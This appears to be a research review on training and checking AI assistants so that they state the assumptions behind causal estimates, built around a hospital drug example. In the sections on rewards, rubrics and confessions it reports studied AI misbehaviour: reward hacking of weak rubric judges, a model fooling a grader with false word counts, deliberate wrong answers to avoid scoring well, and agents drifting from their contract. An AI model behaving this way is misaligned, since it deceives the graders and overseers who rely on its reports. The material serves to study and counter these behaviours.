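Paperwright's safeguards work best on claims that have a source. Paperwright checks every number, quotation and citation against its source and stops a paper that contains an untraceable number. Furman was talking about factual reliability when he told Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, that with fact-checking agents, "what comes out is completely reliable". A fact-checking agent can trace an electricity price to a government file, but no file records what the price would have been without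 the data centre.

### Objections to caveats

The trial of limitations sections supports the objection that readers ignore caveats. Those sections had a median length of 27 words and did not change clinicians' confidence, so a few sentences about frailty may not either. Putting the condition in the same sentence as the number should make it harder to overlook. Researchers could test this prediction by giving each doctor one of the two hospital versions, then telling half of each group that the ward withheld the drug from frail patients. If the second version works, its readers should be more likely than readers of the first to abandon the estimate when they hear this.

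A long list of caveats can also hide the serious one. The fluent hospital version lists confounding first among five limitations, but nothing distinguishes it from coding errors. Ranking the caveats helps, and the main statement can be limited to those that could change the decision. If the hospital would buy the drug as long as it saved at least 1 patient in 100, frailty could change the decision but the five missing patients could not, so a shorter statement could leave them for an appendix.

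The assistant could also mislead readers through the ranking, by considering only a tiny violation of an assumption to push it down the list. If it supposed that 31% of untreated patients and 30% of treated ones were frail, frailty would account for only a quarter of a point and would rank below the missing patients. The statement should therefore give the size of each violation and explain why the assistant chose it, so that a doctor can object.

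Hedging can also protect the author more than it informs the reader. An author who writes that confounding "cannot be ruled out" is safe whatever later evidence shows. Furman warns on his page that his AI papers "may contain mistakes". This is honest and appropriate for an experiment, but the same warning covers all five papers, so it can't help a reader decide which result to doubt. The hospital's statement protects its author less, because anyone can check the patients' notes and may find that the assistant identified the wrong problem.

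An assistant can still name the right threat and then ignore it in its advice. Any recommendation should carry the same condition as the estimate. In the hospital example, the assistant could recommend checking the 400 patients' notes first, and using the drug more widely only if the notes show that treated and untreated patients were about equally frail.

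## Training models to state their assumptions

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This training encourages a model to state an assumption such as "if treated and untreated patients were equally frail" only if the grader gives higher scores to reports that include it, which common grading methods do not do.

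### What common training signals reward

In one training method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the second model learns this preference. A rater who knew nothing about the ward in the earlier example might well choose the hospital report that reads like a journal abstract.

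Another method uses a program to compare the final answer with a reference. Sawarni and colleagues note that causal analysis is commonly evaluated only on a single number, such as the average treatment effect. If the reference is −5 points, a report that gives −5 earns full marks whether or not it mentions frailty.

Grading only the number also rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that always admits when it is unsure with an otherwise similar model that guesses instead. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, the guessing model scores higher. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave to a fair answer containing false claims.

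### When a model should abstain

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − c(1 − p).

This is above zero only when p > c/(1 + c). With no penalty, any chance of being right justifies an answer. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

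Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions. A single model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. With a hidden threshold, a model that answers less often does better under some penalties, and one that answers more often does better under others. They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a separate honesty test has little influence if all the other tests reward guessing.

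A grader can also reward abstention. If abstaining earns *a* points, the confidence threshold for answering becomes (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate abstention rewards can substantially reduce wrong answers without badly hurting accuracy, particularly in larger models.

At the hospital, p is the chance that −5 is close to the true effect, which depends mainly on whether the two groups were equally frail. With a penalty of 3, the assistant should answer −5 only if it puts that chance above 75%. It can't calculate the chance from the records, so it has to estimate it from knowledge of how doctors prescribe. The rule also allows only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, a simplification that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A range or a conditional estimate would be more useful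 to the hospital.

### Scoring a range

Statisticians use the interval score to grade ranges. For an interval from l to u that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the cost is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the nearest end, if the truth lies outside).

Lower is better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each point by which the interval misses the truth costs 40.

| Reported interval | Cost if the effect is −5 | Cost if the drug does nothing |
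|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −2.1 | 5.8 | 89.8 |
| −10 to +2 | 12 | 12 |
| −7.9 to 0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

The ordinary confidence interval is 5.8 points wide. If the drug does nothing, the interval misses the truth by 2.1 points, which adds 40 × 2.1 = 84 to its penalty. If q is the chance that the drug does nothing, the average penalty is 5.8 + 84q. The interval from −10 to +2 always has a penalty of 12, so it is better when q exceeds 6.2/84, or about 7%.

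With a multiplier of 40, honest 95% intervals get the lowest average penalty. Raising the upper end by a small amount always adds that amount to the penalty, but subtracts 40 times as much whenever the truth lies above it. Raising it therefore lowers the average penalty if the truth lies above the upper end more than 1 time in 40, or 2.5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to moving the lower end down, so the best interval leaves a 2.5% chance that the truth lies outside it on each side.

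The interval from −7.9 to 0 allows for the possibility that doctors withheld the drug from frail patients. It scores better than the ordinary interval when q exceeds 2.5%, and it always scores better than the interval from −10 to +2. The score therefore rewards a model for widening its interval in the direction of the likely bias.

Models have room to improve here, since most of their intervals in *CausalDS* did not contain the true effect. But the grader has to know the true effect, so developers can use the score only with simulated data or questions that a trial later answered. The model also still needs to tell a doctor who sees an interval ending at 0 that frailty is why it ends there.

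### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tried several kinds of training that could help, mostly on other tasks.

| Method | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|
| Synthetic causal worlds | Causal calculations, with the causal model supplied |
| Rewards for calibrated confidence | General-knowledge and maths questions |
| Rewards for naming missing information | Maths and other questions that cannot be answered as posed |
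| Rubrics | Medical and science questions |
| Separately rewarded self-reports | Tests designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking or false claims |
| Written honesty norms | Nothing published on causal reports |

Only the synthetic worlds involve causal questions, and there the model received the assumptions. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to state identification assumptions it wasn't given.

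### Synthetic worlds

Simulated data are useful for training as well as testing because a program can grade the answers and the developer can control the confounding. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes a generator with an adjustable level of hidden confounding. In all 50 of its test worlds, two variables were negatively correlated even though raising one increased the other.

In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) used language models to build causal systems as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Running a program gives the answer to any question about what would happen if a variable changed. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, attempt such questions and trained it further on its correct solutions. The training systems used meaningless four-letter variable names, so the model could not rely on what it already knew about a subject.

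| Model | New systems with meaningless names | Medical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The gain on medical systems was about half the gain on systems like those in training. A newer and slightly larger model without the special training did better on the medical systems than the trained model, so synthetic practice did not make up for weaker general ability.

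In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models complete causal diagrams with every probability filled in. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning worked better on questions about associations and interventions than training on reference answers did. It also reduced errors such as confusing an intervention with an observation. Models with 3 billion parameters stopped working through the calculation and gave only an answer.

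*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) describes models trained to apply principles such as the backdoor criterion for choosing adjustment variables, and cautions that they are not meant as general-purpose tools for causal inference.

All of this is practice at working out what follows from a causal model. The hospital's assistant has the harder task of noticing that its causal model may be wrong because it omits frailty. Astorga and colleagues leave it to future work to have models supply or ask for missing parts of the causal model.

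Training for the hospital's problem could use sets of stories that share one table of results. In one story, doctors gave the drug by lottery, so −5 is the right estimate. In another, they withheld it from frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, so the right answer is a range. A third story omits how doctors chose, so the right response is to state what further information is needed. Because the table is the same in every story, the model can score well only by considering how the data arose.

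The stories would also have to vary in less obvious ways, or the model might learn to abstain whenever a story mentions an unrecorded variable. Many models in *CausalDS* wrongly abstained in this way when a measured intermediate step still allowed an estimate.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A model's confidence is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

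1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

When the model states 90% confidence, it gets a reward of 0.99 if its answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence is also p, and that highest average is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

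In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) connect such rewards to the abstention threshold. Suppose an exam draws a random threshold t for each question from the density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely. If the model answers whenever its confidence exceeds t, and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, its average score is exactly the RLCR reward.

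A badly chosen reward can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), where q is the model's stated confidence. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right then earns about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero earns about 0. Tan and colleagues showed that training with such rewards can produce this behaviour on practical datasets. They also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, which may suit reports that doctors will act on.

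Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that required facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, much as the hospital's database lacks a column for frailty. On ordinary questions of the same type, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same, at 62% and 63%. The method still helped on six unfamiliar datasets, but less: the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 after training on correctness alone and 40 before any such training.

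Good calibration on causal questions would not be enough for the hospital. Like a learned identifiability score, the confidence figure might reflect only how common hidden confounding was in the training data. The figure would also combine the risk of a coding error with the risk that frailty explains the result, and a doctor can help with only the second.

### Rewards for naming what is missing

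Training can also reward a model for explaining why a question has no answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model on about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y.

On unanswerable questions, the model scores 0.3 for saying "I don't know", 1.0 if it also correctly identifies what is missing, and 0 if it answers. On answerable questions, it scores 1 for a right answer and -1 for "I don't know", which discourages it from abstaining too often.

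These rewards favor abstention more when a model can explain why it is abstaining. Suppose a model would get an answerable question right half the time. It should abstain once the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 60% if it can name what is missing, or 83% if it can't.

Liang and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1, and still did well on answerable ones. If the same training were adapted to causal questions, the answer "the records omit frailty, which may have influenced who got the drug" would receive full marks, while "confounding is possible" would receive 0.3. Someone would have to write a reference explanation for each training case, and a careless explanation would train the model to name the wrong confounder.

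### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge, usually another language model, checks one by one. Developers use rubrics for answers that a program can't mark right or wrong. If g is 1 when the judge finds a criterion true of the answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = [Σ w·g over desirable criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over undesirable criteria] / Σ |w|.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions, using a judge model to decide which rubric criteria each answer met. They then had three stronger models check the judge's decisions. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the trained models increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between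 15% and 21%.

Many of these mistakes would matter when grading a statement of assumptions. In a third of them, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some. In another 17%, it gave credit to an answer that made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. Such a judge might give full marks to "the drug saves 5 patients in 100" even when the item also requires the answer to state the condition of equal frailty.

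Training a model with a stronger judge can't fix a bad rubric. After one model was trained this way, judges compared its medical answers with those it gave before training. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

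Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward, although their evidence is correlational. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes one criterion that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy by adding the same sentence to every answer. A model could just as easily satisfy a criterion that rewards mentioning confounding by always adding "Residual confounding cannot be ruled out."

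In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) grade uncertainty on a scale from 1 to 5 that discourages boilerplate. A generic hedge scores 2, and naming the source of the uncertainty scores 3. A 5 requires separating what is established from what is unresolved and, where relevant, proposing a next step. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters give the same scores.

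For the hospital, a rubric might contain these items:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names frailty as a possible confounder that the records omit | +3 |
| Gives a difference in frailty that would reduce the effect to zero, with correct arithmetic | +4 |
| States the condition of equal frailty in the same sentence as the estimate | +3 |
| Recommends wider use of the drug without that condition | −4 |
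| Offers a check that also leaves out frailty as evidence that the result is robust | −3 |
| Declines to estimate without naming a specific problem | −2 |
| Includes a caveat that would fit any observational study | −1 |

The fluent report from the earlier comparison would score 2 out of 20, because it earns points only for giving an estimate. The more useful report would score 20. If the rubric only required a mention of confounding, a sensitivity analysis and a list of limitations, the fluent report would get full marks.

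This rubric can reward a model for refusing to answer. A report that said only "We cannot estimate this effect because confounding is always possible" would score 7 out of 20, because it avoids the two heaviest penalties. A model that initially wrote fluent reports could therefore raise its score by refusing to answer. It would be safer to give every unexplained refusal a zero.

The model might also learn to name frailty in every report. Training should therefore include cases where the hospital recorded frailty or assigned the drug at random, and should penalize the model for calling frailty a missing confounder in those cases. Planting a known flaw in an analysis is one way to test whether the model's statement depends on the data it was given.

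Other researchers have proposed protections against gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model doesn't train on a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training. Neither removes the judge's biases, which can include a preference for long answers, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

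### Separately rewarded self-reports

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, that the model writes after its main answer. The model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the main answer, so the model gains no reward by hiding it.

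OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a percentage of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so the percentage of violations it failed to admit would be higher.

In another experiment, the model had to write sentences of exact lengths for a grader that was bad at counting. It learned to fool the grader by labelling sentences with false word counts. The grader for its confessions was just as weak, yet by the end of training the model admitted nearly all its failures.

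Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that models admit faults in confessions because doing so is easier than inventing a convincing lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, a lie may also fool the grader half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated. If the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

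In later tests, training generally made models more likely to admit bad behaviour, but results on one test appeared to get worse. In that test, the model deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid scoring too well. It often admitted that the answers were wrong but did not admit why it had given them.

In causal reports, confessions are most promising for faults the assistant can see in its own work, such as running 40 analyses and reporting one, or dropping patients without saying so. The grader doesn't need to know the right answer, so developers could use the method on real studies, where nobody knows the true effect.

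But an assistant can't confess to omitting frailty if it never considered it. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, and Barak and colleagues warn that models may not confess to things nobody thought to ask about. A developer could therefore add a standard question to the confession: "Which characteristics may have influenced who was treated but do not appear in the data?" The answer should also go into the report, because a doctor won't normally see the confession.

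### Written honesty norms

Developers also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and hopes that confessions, combined with other techniques, will help ensure that its models follow such policies. Mahmoud and colleagues trace the use of written criteria as rewards to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a fixed set of general principles.

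A general principle such as "be honest about uncertainty" is too vague for causal reports, because a model could claim to follow it by adding that confounding cannot be ruled out. A more useful norm might read:

When an estimate depends on a claim that the data cannot confirm, the assistant should state that claim in the same sentence as the estimate. It should also say what would make the claim false and how much the estimate would then change. Any advice it gives should keep the condition.

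Each of these requirements can be a rubric item, because judges can check it. The requirements can also be among the instructions listed in a model's confession. A model that had left frailty out of its report would then have to state in the confession whether it had followed the norm, even if the user had asked only for a number.

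## Checking the stated assumptions

Suppose the hospital's assistant has written that, assuming treated and untreated patients were equally frail, the drug saves about 5 patients in 100. Someone should check that statement before the hospital acts on it. The checker can judge how well the reported evidence supports the assumption and whether the assistant has named the main threat to it, but can't compare the estimate with the drug's true effect, because nobody knows what that is.

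### Auditing the evidence

*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGUS, which audits difference-in-differences studies in this way. The same team built CausalVerify, the benchmark in which models commit to a design before seeing any data. ARGUS follows a rubric with 11 parts, including parallel trends, anticipation, spillovers between groups, the choice of comparison group, other policies that began at the same time, and data quality. For each part, the rubric gives the assumption, a pattern the data should show if it holds, and the evidence a credible paper would report. For parallel trends, that evidence is an event-study plot or a pre-trend test with estimates near zero before the policy.

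For each part, ARGUS searches the paper for a fixed list of terms, such as "pre-trend" and "event study", and keeps up to four matching passages. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, then labels each passage as highly relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. If every passage is irrelevant, ARGUS records "unknown". Otherwise, the model assesses whether the evidence adequately supports the assumption and rates the risk as low, medium or high. A human reviewer gets the ratings along with the reasons and passages behind them. An audit costs about 25 cents per paper.

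The ratings describe the evidence, not the author's candour. In the earlier example of hospitals that adopted the drug, the assistant admitted that the records don't show whether those hospitals also hired more nurses. ARGUS might well rate this as high risk, because the report has no evidence to rule it out. A report that never mentioned other changes could get "unknown". A developer who trained an assistant to avoid high ratings might therefore teach it to leave out the admission. A checker should give one score for stating the assumption and a separate one for the evidence behind it.

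### Planting flaws to test the checker

Zhang and colleagues tested ARGUS without knowing any true effects by planting flaws, one at a time, in a short study they had invented. The study was about an environmental policy and, before they changed it, reported evidence on all 11 parts of the rubric. To plant a flaw, they either deleted the section that contained the evidence or rewrote a section so that it described a faulty design. A checker counted as detecting the flaw if it rated the affected part as medium or high risk. A second test used 33 flaws, three for each part.

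| Checker | Model calls per paper | First test, flaws detected | Second test, flaws detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0 | 2 of 11 (18%) | 8 of 33 (24%) |
| One prompt with the whole paper | 1 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 24 of 33 (73%) |
| One prompt for each part, with the whole paper | 11 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 29 of 33 (88%) |
| ARGUS | up to 22 | 8 of 11 (73%) | 25 of 33 (76%) |

The keyword search did badly because flawed and sound studies use mostly the same words. ARGUS did better, but simpler prompts without retrieval detected more of the first 11 flaws. ARGUS missed three flaws, all deletions, because its search found nothing relevant and it answered "unknown" when the correct response was a warning. A model that reads a whole short study can notice that a section is missing.

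The ranking of the three model-based checkers is unsettled. The differences between them in the second test were not statistically significant. In June 2026, the same code detected all 11 flaws with ARGUS but only 45% of them with a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce those figures in July and don't know why.

An even earlier result, from the first version of the test, was 100% because the detector searched for the same phrases that the testers had used to plant the flaws. They had added sentences that named each flaw, for example by reporting "non-zero pre-period coefficients". Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the flaws as ordinary prose and added an automatic check that rejects any test paper containing the detector's phrases. Anyone testing the hospital's assistant could make the same mistake. If the description of the data says "frailty was not recorded and may confound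 the result", the assistant can pass by copying that sentence.

Detection rates also mean little unless the checker rarely flags sound studies, because a checker that flagged everything would detect every flaw. With Claude Opus 4.8 in place of GPT-4o, ARGUS detected 30 of the 33 flaws, but in 27 of the 33 cases it had already rated the same part of the unflawed study as medium or high risk.

### ARGUS on real papers

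Zhang and colleagues next ran ARGUS on 26 economics papers, none of which evaluated a climate policy in the narrow sense. ARGUS returned "unknown" in about 40% of its assessments. The search often failed because the discussion of an assumption was scattered through a paper, or the evidence was in a figure that ARGUS can't read.

For five of the papers, two people from outside the team rated every part of the rubric and then resolved their disagreements, which produced 55 ratings. ARGUS abstained on 22 of the same items and rated the other 33. It rated the risk higher than the people had in 25 of those 33, and never lower. It gave 24 high ratings, while the people gave two in all 55.

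Most of the excess came from weak search results. A full paper usually contains some passage with the right vocabulary, so ARGUS passed an off-target passage to the model. The model found no evidence there and rated the risk as high, even when the evidence was elsewhere in the paper. The abstentions had a similar cause, since both human raters had found relevant evidence in 19 of the 22.

Zhang and colleagues tried lowering a high rating to medium whenever the search had found only partly relevant passages. The ratings then matched the human ratings exactly in 25 of 33 cases, up from 8. However, they had derived the rule from the same five papers, and a checker that always answered "medium" would have matched 26.

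Giving the model the whole paper would avoid the search problem, but it might produce too many confident answers. When GPT-4o read whole papers and was allowed to answer "unknown" sparingly, it did so once in 275 assessments. Nobody has enough human ratings to say which approach is more accurate. For now, a high rating from ARGUS is a reason to read that part of the paper, but too weak a basis for rejecting the paper.

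### Tests of the statement itself

Three proposed tests could show whether an assistant's caveats depend on the specific study it is discussing, which an audit like this doesn't show. No published study appears to have run these tests on written causal reports.

The first test, a *story swap*, adapts the earlier idea for training stories. The tester keeps the hospital's table and changes only whether doctors assigned the drug by drawing lots or by judging who could tolerate it. A good report should treat frailty as a serious threat only when doctors used their judgement. The tester should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the hospital's city, and confirm that the caveats stay the same.

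*CausalDS* has some of what such a test needs, including a language model that checks that each story contains every direct cause and adds no others. But its stories must state each causal relationship, including those involving unrecorded factors. The story for the hospital test should instead describe how the doctors worked and leave the assistant to infer that frailty matters.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) is the closest existing work. It studies how a model's caution about causal claims changes with the context of the request. It counts an answer as cautious if it says the evidence is insufficient, identifies the obstacles to a causal conclusion, and proposes further checks. Its examples of obstacles are categories such as confounding and selection bias, so an answer might qualify without naming a specific obstacle such as frailty. A story-swap test needs answers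 to name the specific obstacle.

The second proposal is a *deletion test*. The tester removes an important confounder, and all mention of it, from a dataset and checks whether the assistant names it. The tester can also grade the assistant's estimate of the bias, because adjusting for the deleted column shows how far the estimated effect should move. In world B, adjusting for frailty would move the effect from −5 to 0, so a good report would warn of a bias of about −5.

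Like the training, the test needs cases in which frailty is not a missing confounder. If the assistant names frailty in 90 of 100 reports after it is deleted from the data, that is much less impressive if the assistant also names it in 80 of 100 reports on hospitals that assigned the drug by lottery. Famous datasets make poor tests because a model may remember which variables they contain. A hospital could instead delete a variable such as blood pressure from its own records and check whether the assistant notices, before relying on it to notice that frailty is missing.

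A model can name a confounder without recovering its values. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method it calls "assumption-light", in which a model names a missing confounder, such as economic status, and then fills in a value for each person from the other columns. In worlds A and B, the result would still depend on the assumption that the model guessed each patient's frailty well enough. The two worlds have identical records, so a model would fill in the same frailty values in both, and adjusting for them would give the same answer.

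The third proposal tests whether a caveat would fit any study. The tester collects caveats from ten reports, removes giveaways such as drug names, and asks a judge to match each one to its study. Random matching gets one right on average, so a score near one means the caveats are boilerplate. A high score shows only that they are specific. An assistant could warn about the hospital's unusual shift pattern, which would be easy to match, and still fail to mention frailty.

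### Comparison with randomised trials

Sometimes researchers have run a randomised trial on the same question, and its result is close to the true effect. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) report on RCT-DUPLICATE, which emulated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. The researchers chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders they could measure in the claims. They tried to balance the treatment groups on more than 100 patient characteristics and registered each protocol before comparing outcomes.

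The correlation between the trial results and the emulations was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could emulate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. They devised this split after the fact, so these two figures are weaker evidence than the overall one. Individual trials show what adjustment can and can't do. In the table, a ratio below 1 favours the drug under study.

| Trial | Claims data before full adjustment | Claims data after adjustment | Trial result |
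|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes drug, heart disease and stroke) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

In the first two, adjustment moved the estimate most of the way to the trial's result. For IMPACT, the adjusted estimate suggested harm (interval 1.04 to 1.23), while the trial found a benefit (interval 0.80 to 0.90). Anyone relying on the claims data would have drawn the wrong conclusion with apparent confidence.

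A gap like this doesn't prove that the researchers missed a confounder. Wang and Schneeweiss write that chance, leftover confounding and differences in design are hard to separate. Slides from an FDA (2026) webinar list design problems including trials that stopped patients' existing treatment at randomisation and treatments that began in hospital, where claims data don't record them properly. Wang and colleagues' 2026 review summarises a later analysis in which these two problems and delayed drug effects explained a substantial part of the disagreement.

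Agreement can also be misleading. One of the project's measures divides the difference between the two estimates by its standard error:

z = (trial estimate − observational estimate) / √(SE²_trial + SE²_obs).

The two estimates agree if z is between −1.96 and 1.96. Suppose a trial of the hospital's drug finds no effect, with an interval from −3 to +3 points. Comparing this result with the hospital's estimate of −5 gives a z of about 2.3, which counts as disagreement. If a smaller trial also finds no effect but has an interval from −6 to +6, z is about 1.5, which counts as agreement even though the smaller trial hasn't made the hospital's assumption any more credible.

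A language model may have read a trial's results during training, so unfinished trials are the cleanest test of an AI assistant. The assistant would have to record its estimate, the main threat to it and the range it considers plausible before anyone knows the answer. Only two of the 32 trials were unfinished when the researchers emulated them, and both emulations came close to the eventual results. Trials are slow and expensive, though, and many policy questions will never have one.

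### Rerunning the analysis

Far more studies come with data and code than with a matching trial. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language-model workflow on 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. Many earlier reproducibility studies covered dozens or hundreds of articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78%.

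The workflow also tested how much results depend on small amounts of data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. These articles aren't necessarily wrong, because an article may report many estimates, and one close to zero can easily double. But a reader would want to know if a main result depended on one unit.

The hospital's estimate would do very well on this check, since removing one treated patient who died changes it only from −5.0 to −5.1. The change would be the same in world B, where the drug does nothing. Rerunning the code also gives the same answer in both worlds. The workflow proposed extensions to 923 articles, but it keeps to each article's own assumptions. Schwartz and colleagues write that it "does not aim to evaluate articles".

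*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) addresses the search that comes before a result. A written contract specifies what the agent should look for. The agent may edit one script but not the separate program that scores each version. A log records every attempt, including failures. After the search, the researcher scores the chosen script once on data the agent never had.

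Shin used this loop to look for better ways to combine forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Three searches ran 661 experiments in total, and all three found methods that beat a simple average of the forecasts on the original data. The table shows each method's typical error as a percentage of the simple average's error.

| Search | Original data | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 94% |
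| 2 | 51% | 81% |
| 3 | 81% | 109% |

Two of the three methods still showed gains on later data, but with only 36 quarters, none of these gains was statistically significant. The contract told the agent not to combine the method with others, but the searches drifted into doing so as progress slowed. This drift was visible in the log but not in the scores. The instructions were partly responsible, because the contract had also encouraged "more radical approaches".

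Shin's log would suit causal work well because it would show a hospital whether the assistant had changed the eligibility rules or tried 40 sets of adjustment variables. The scoring is harder to transfer. Researchers can eventually compare a forecast with the real growth figure, but no later record shows how treated patients would have fared without the drug. If the hospital reserved next year's patient data for a test, and doctors still withheld the drug from frail patients, the new estimate would be −5 again.

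### Trying to refute the result

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose a "falsification-first standard" for AI-assisted claims that don't come from experiments. The agent that produces a result should also make the best attempt to refute it, and the author should report that attempt with the result. Part of their argument is that researchers under pressure to publish used to have little reason to spend time on one more check, but an agent that can produce analyses with almost no effort can attempt refutations just as easily.

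Two agents were given the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood were less depressed, the other had to find no association, and both succeeded. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 additional units of vitamin D, with an interval from −0.068 to −0.023. The second reported no evidence of an association, but its interval, −0.050 to +0.060 in the same units, includes the first agent's estimate, so the two estimates are compatible even though the agents' conclusions conflict.

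Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, an agent that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, as evidence that refutation can be automated. It designs a sequence of tests that could refute a hypothesis and limits the rate of false positives. It performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctoral-level training and took much less time. But it works only with existing databases, and Fa and Culjak argue that only new experiments can rule out many competing explanations. They would treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until someone runs those experiments.

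That standard is too strict for a hospital that has to decide now, but the demand for a serious attempt at refutation is sound, and a serious attempt is one that could succeed. The earlier negative control, which compared falls in the year before admission, could reveal the difference in frailty. To get a clean report, an assistant might instead test whether the drug "changed" patients' blood types, which could not reveal that difference because blood type has little to do with frailty. The assistant should therefore say what each test would have shown if frailty explained the result.

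### Whether checks should filter research

Once software can run these checks, journals and funders may want to use the results to decide which studies deserve attention. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues against this. She supports using AI for integrity filtering, which looks for basic faults such as invented citations or code that doesn't reproduce the reported numbers. Epistemic filtering uses signs such as robustness, replication and preregistration to rank or reject work as science, and she objects to using AI for this unless the developers justify it.

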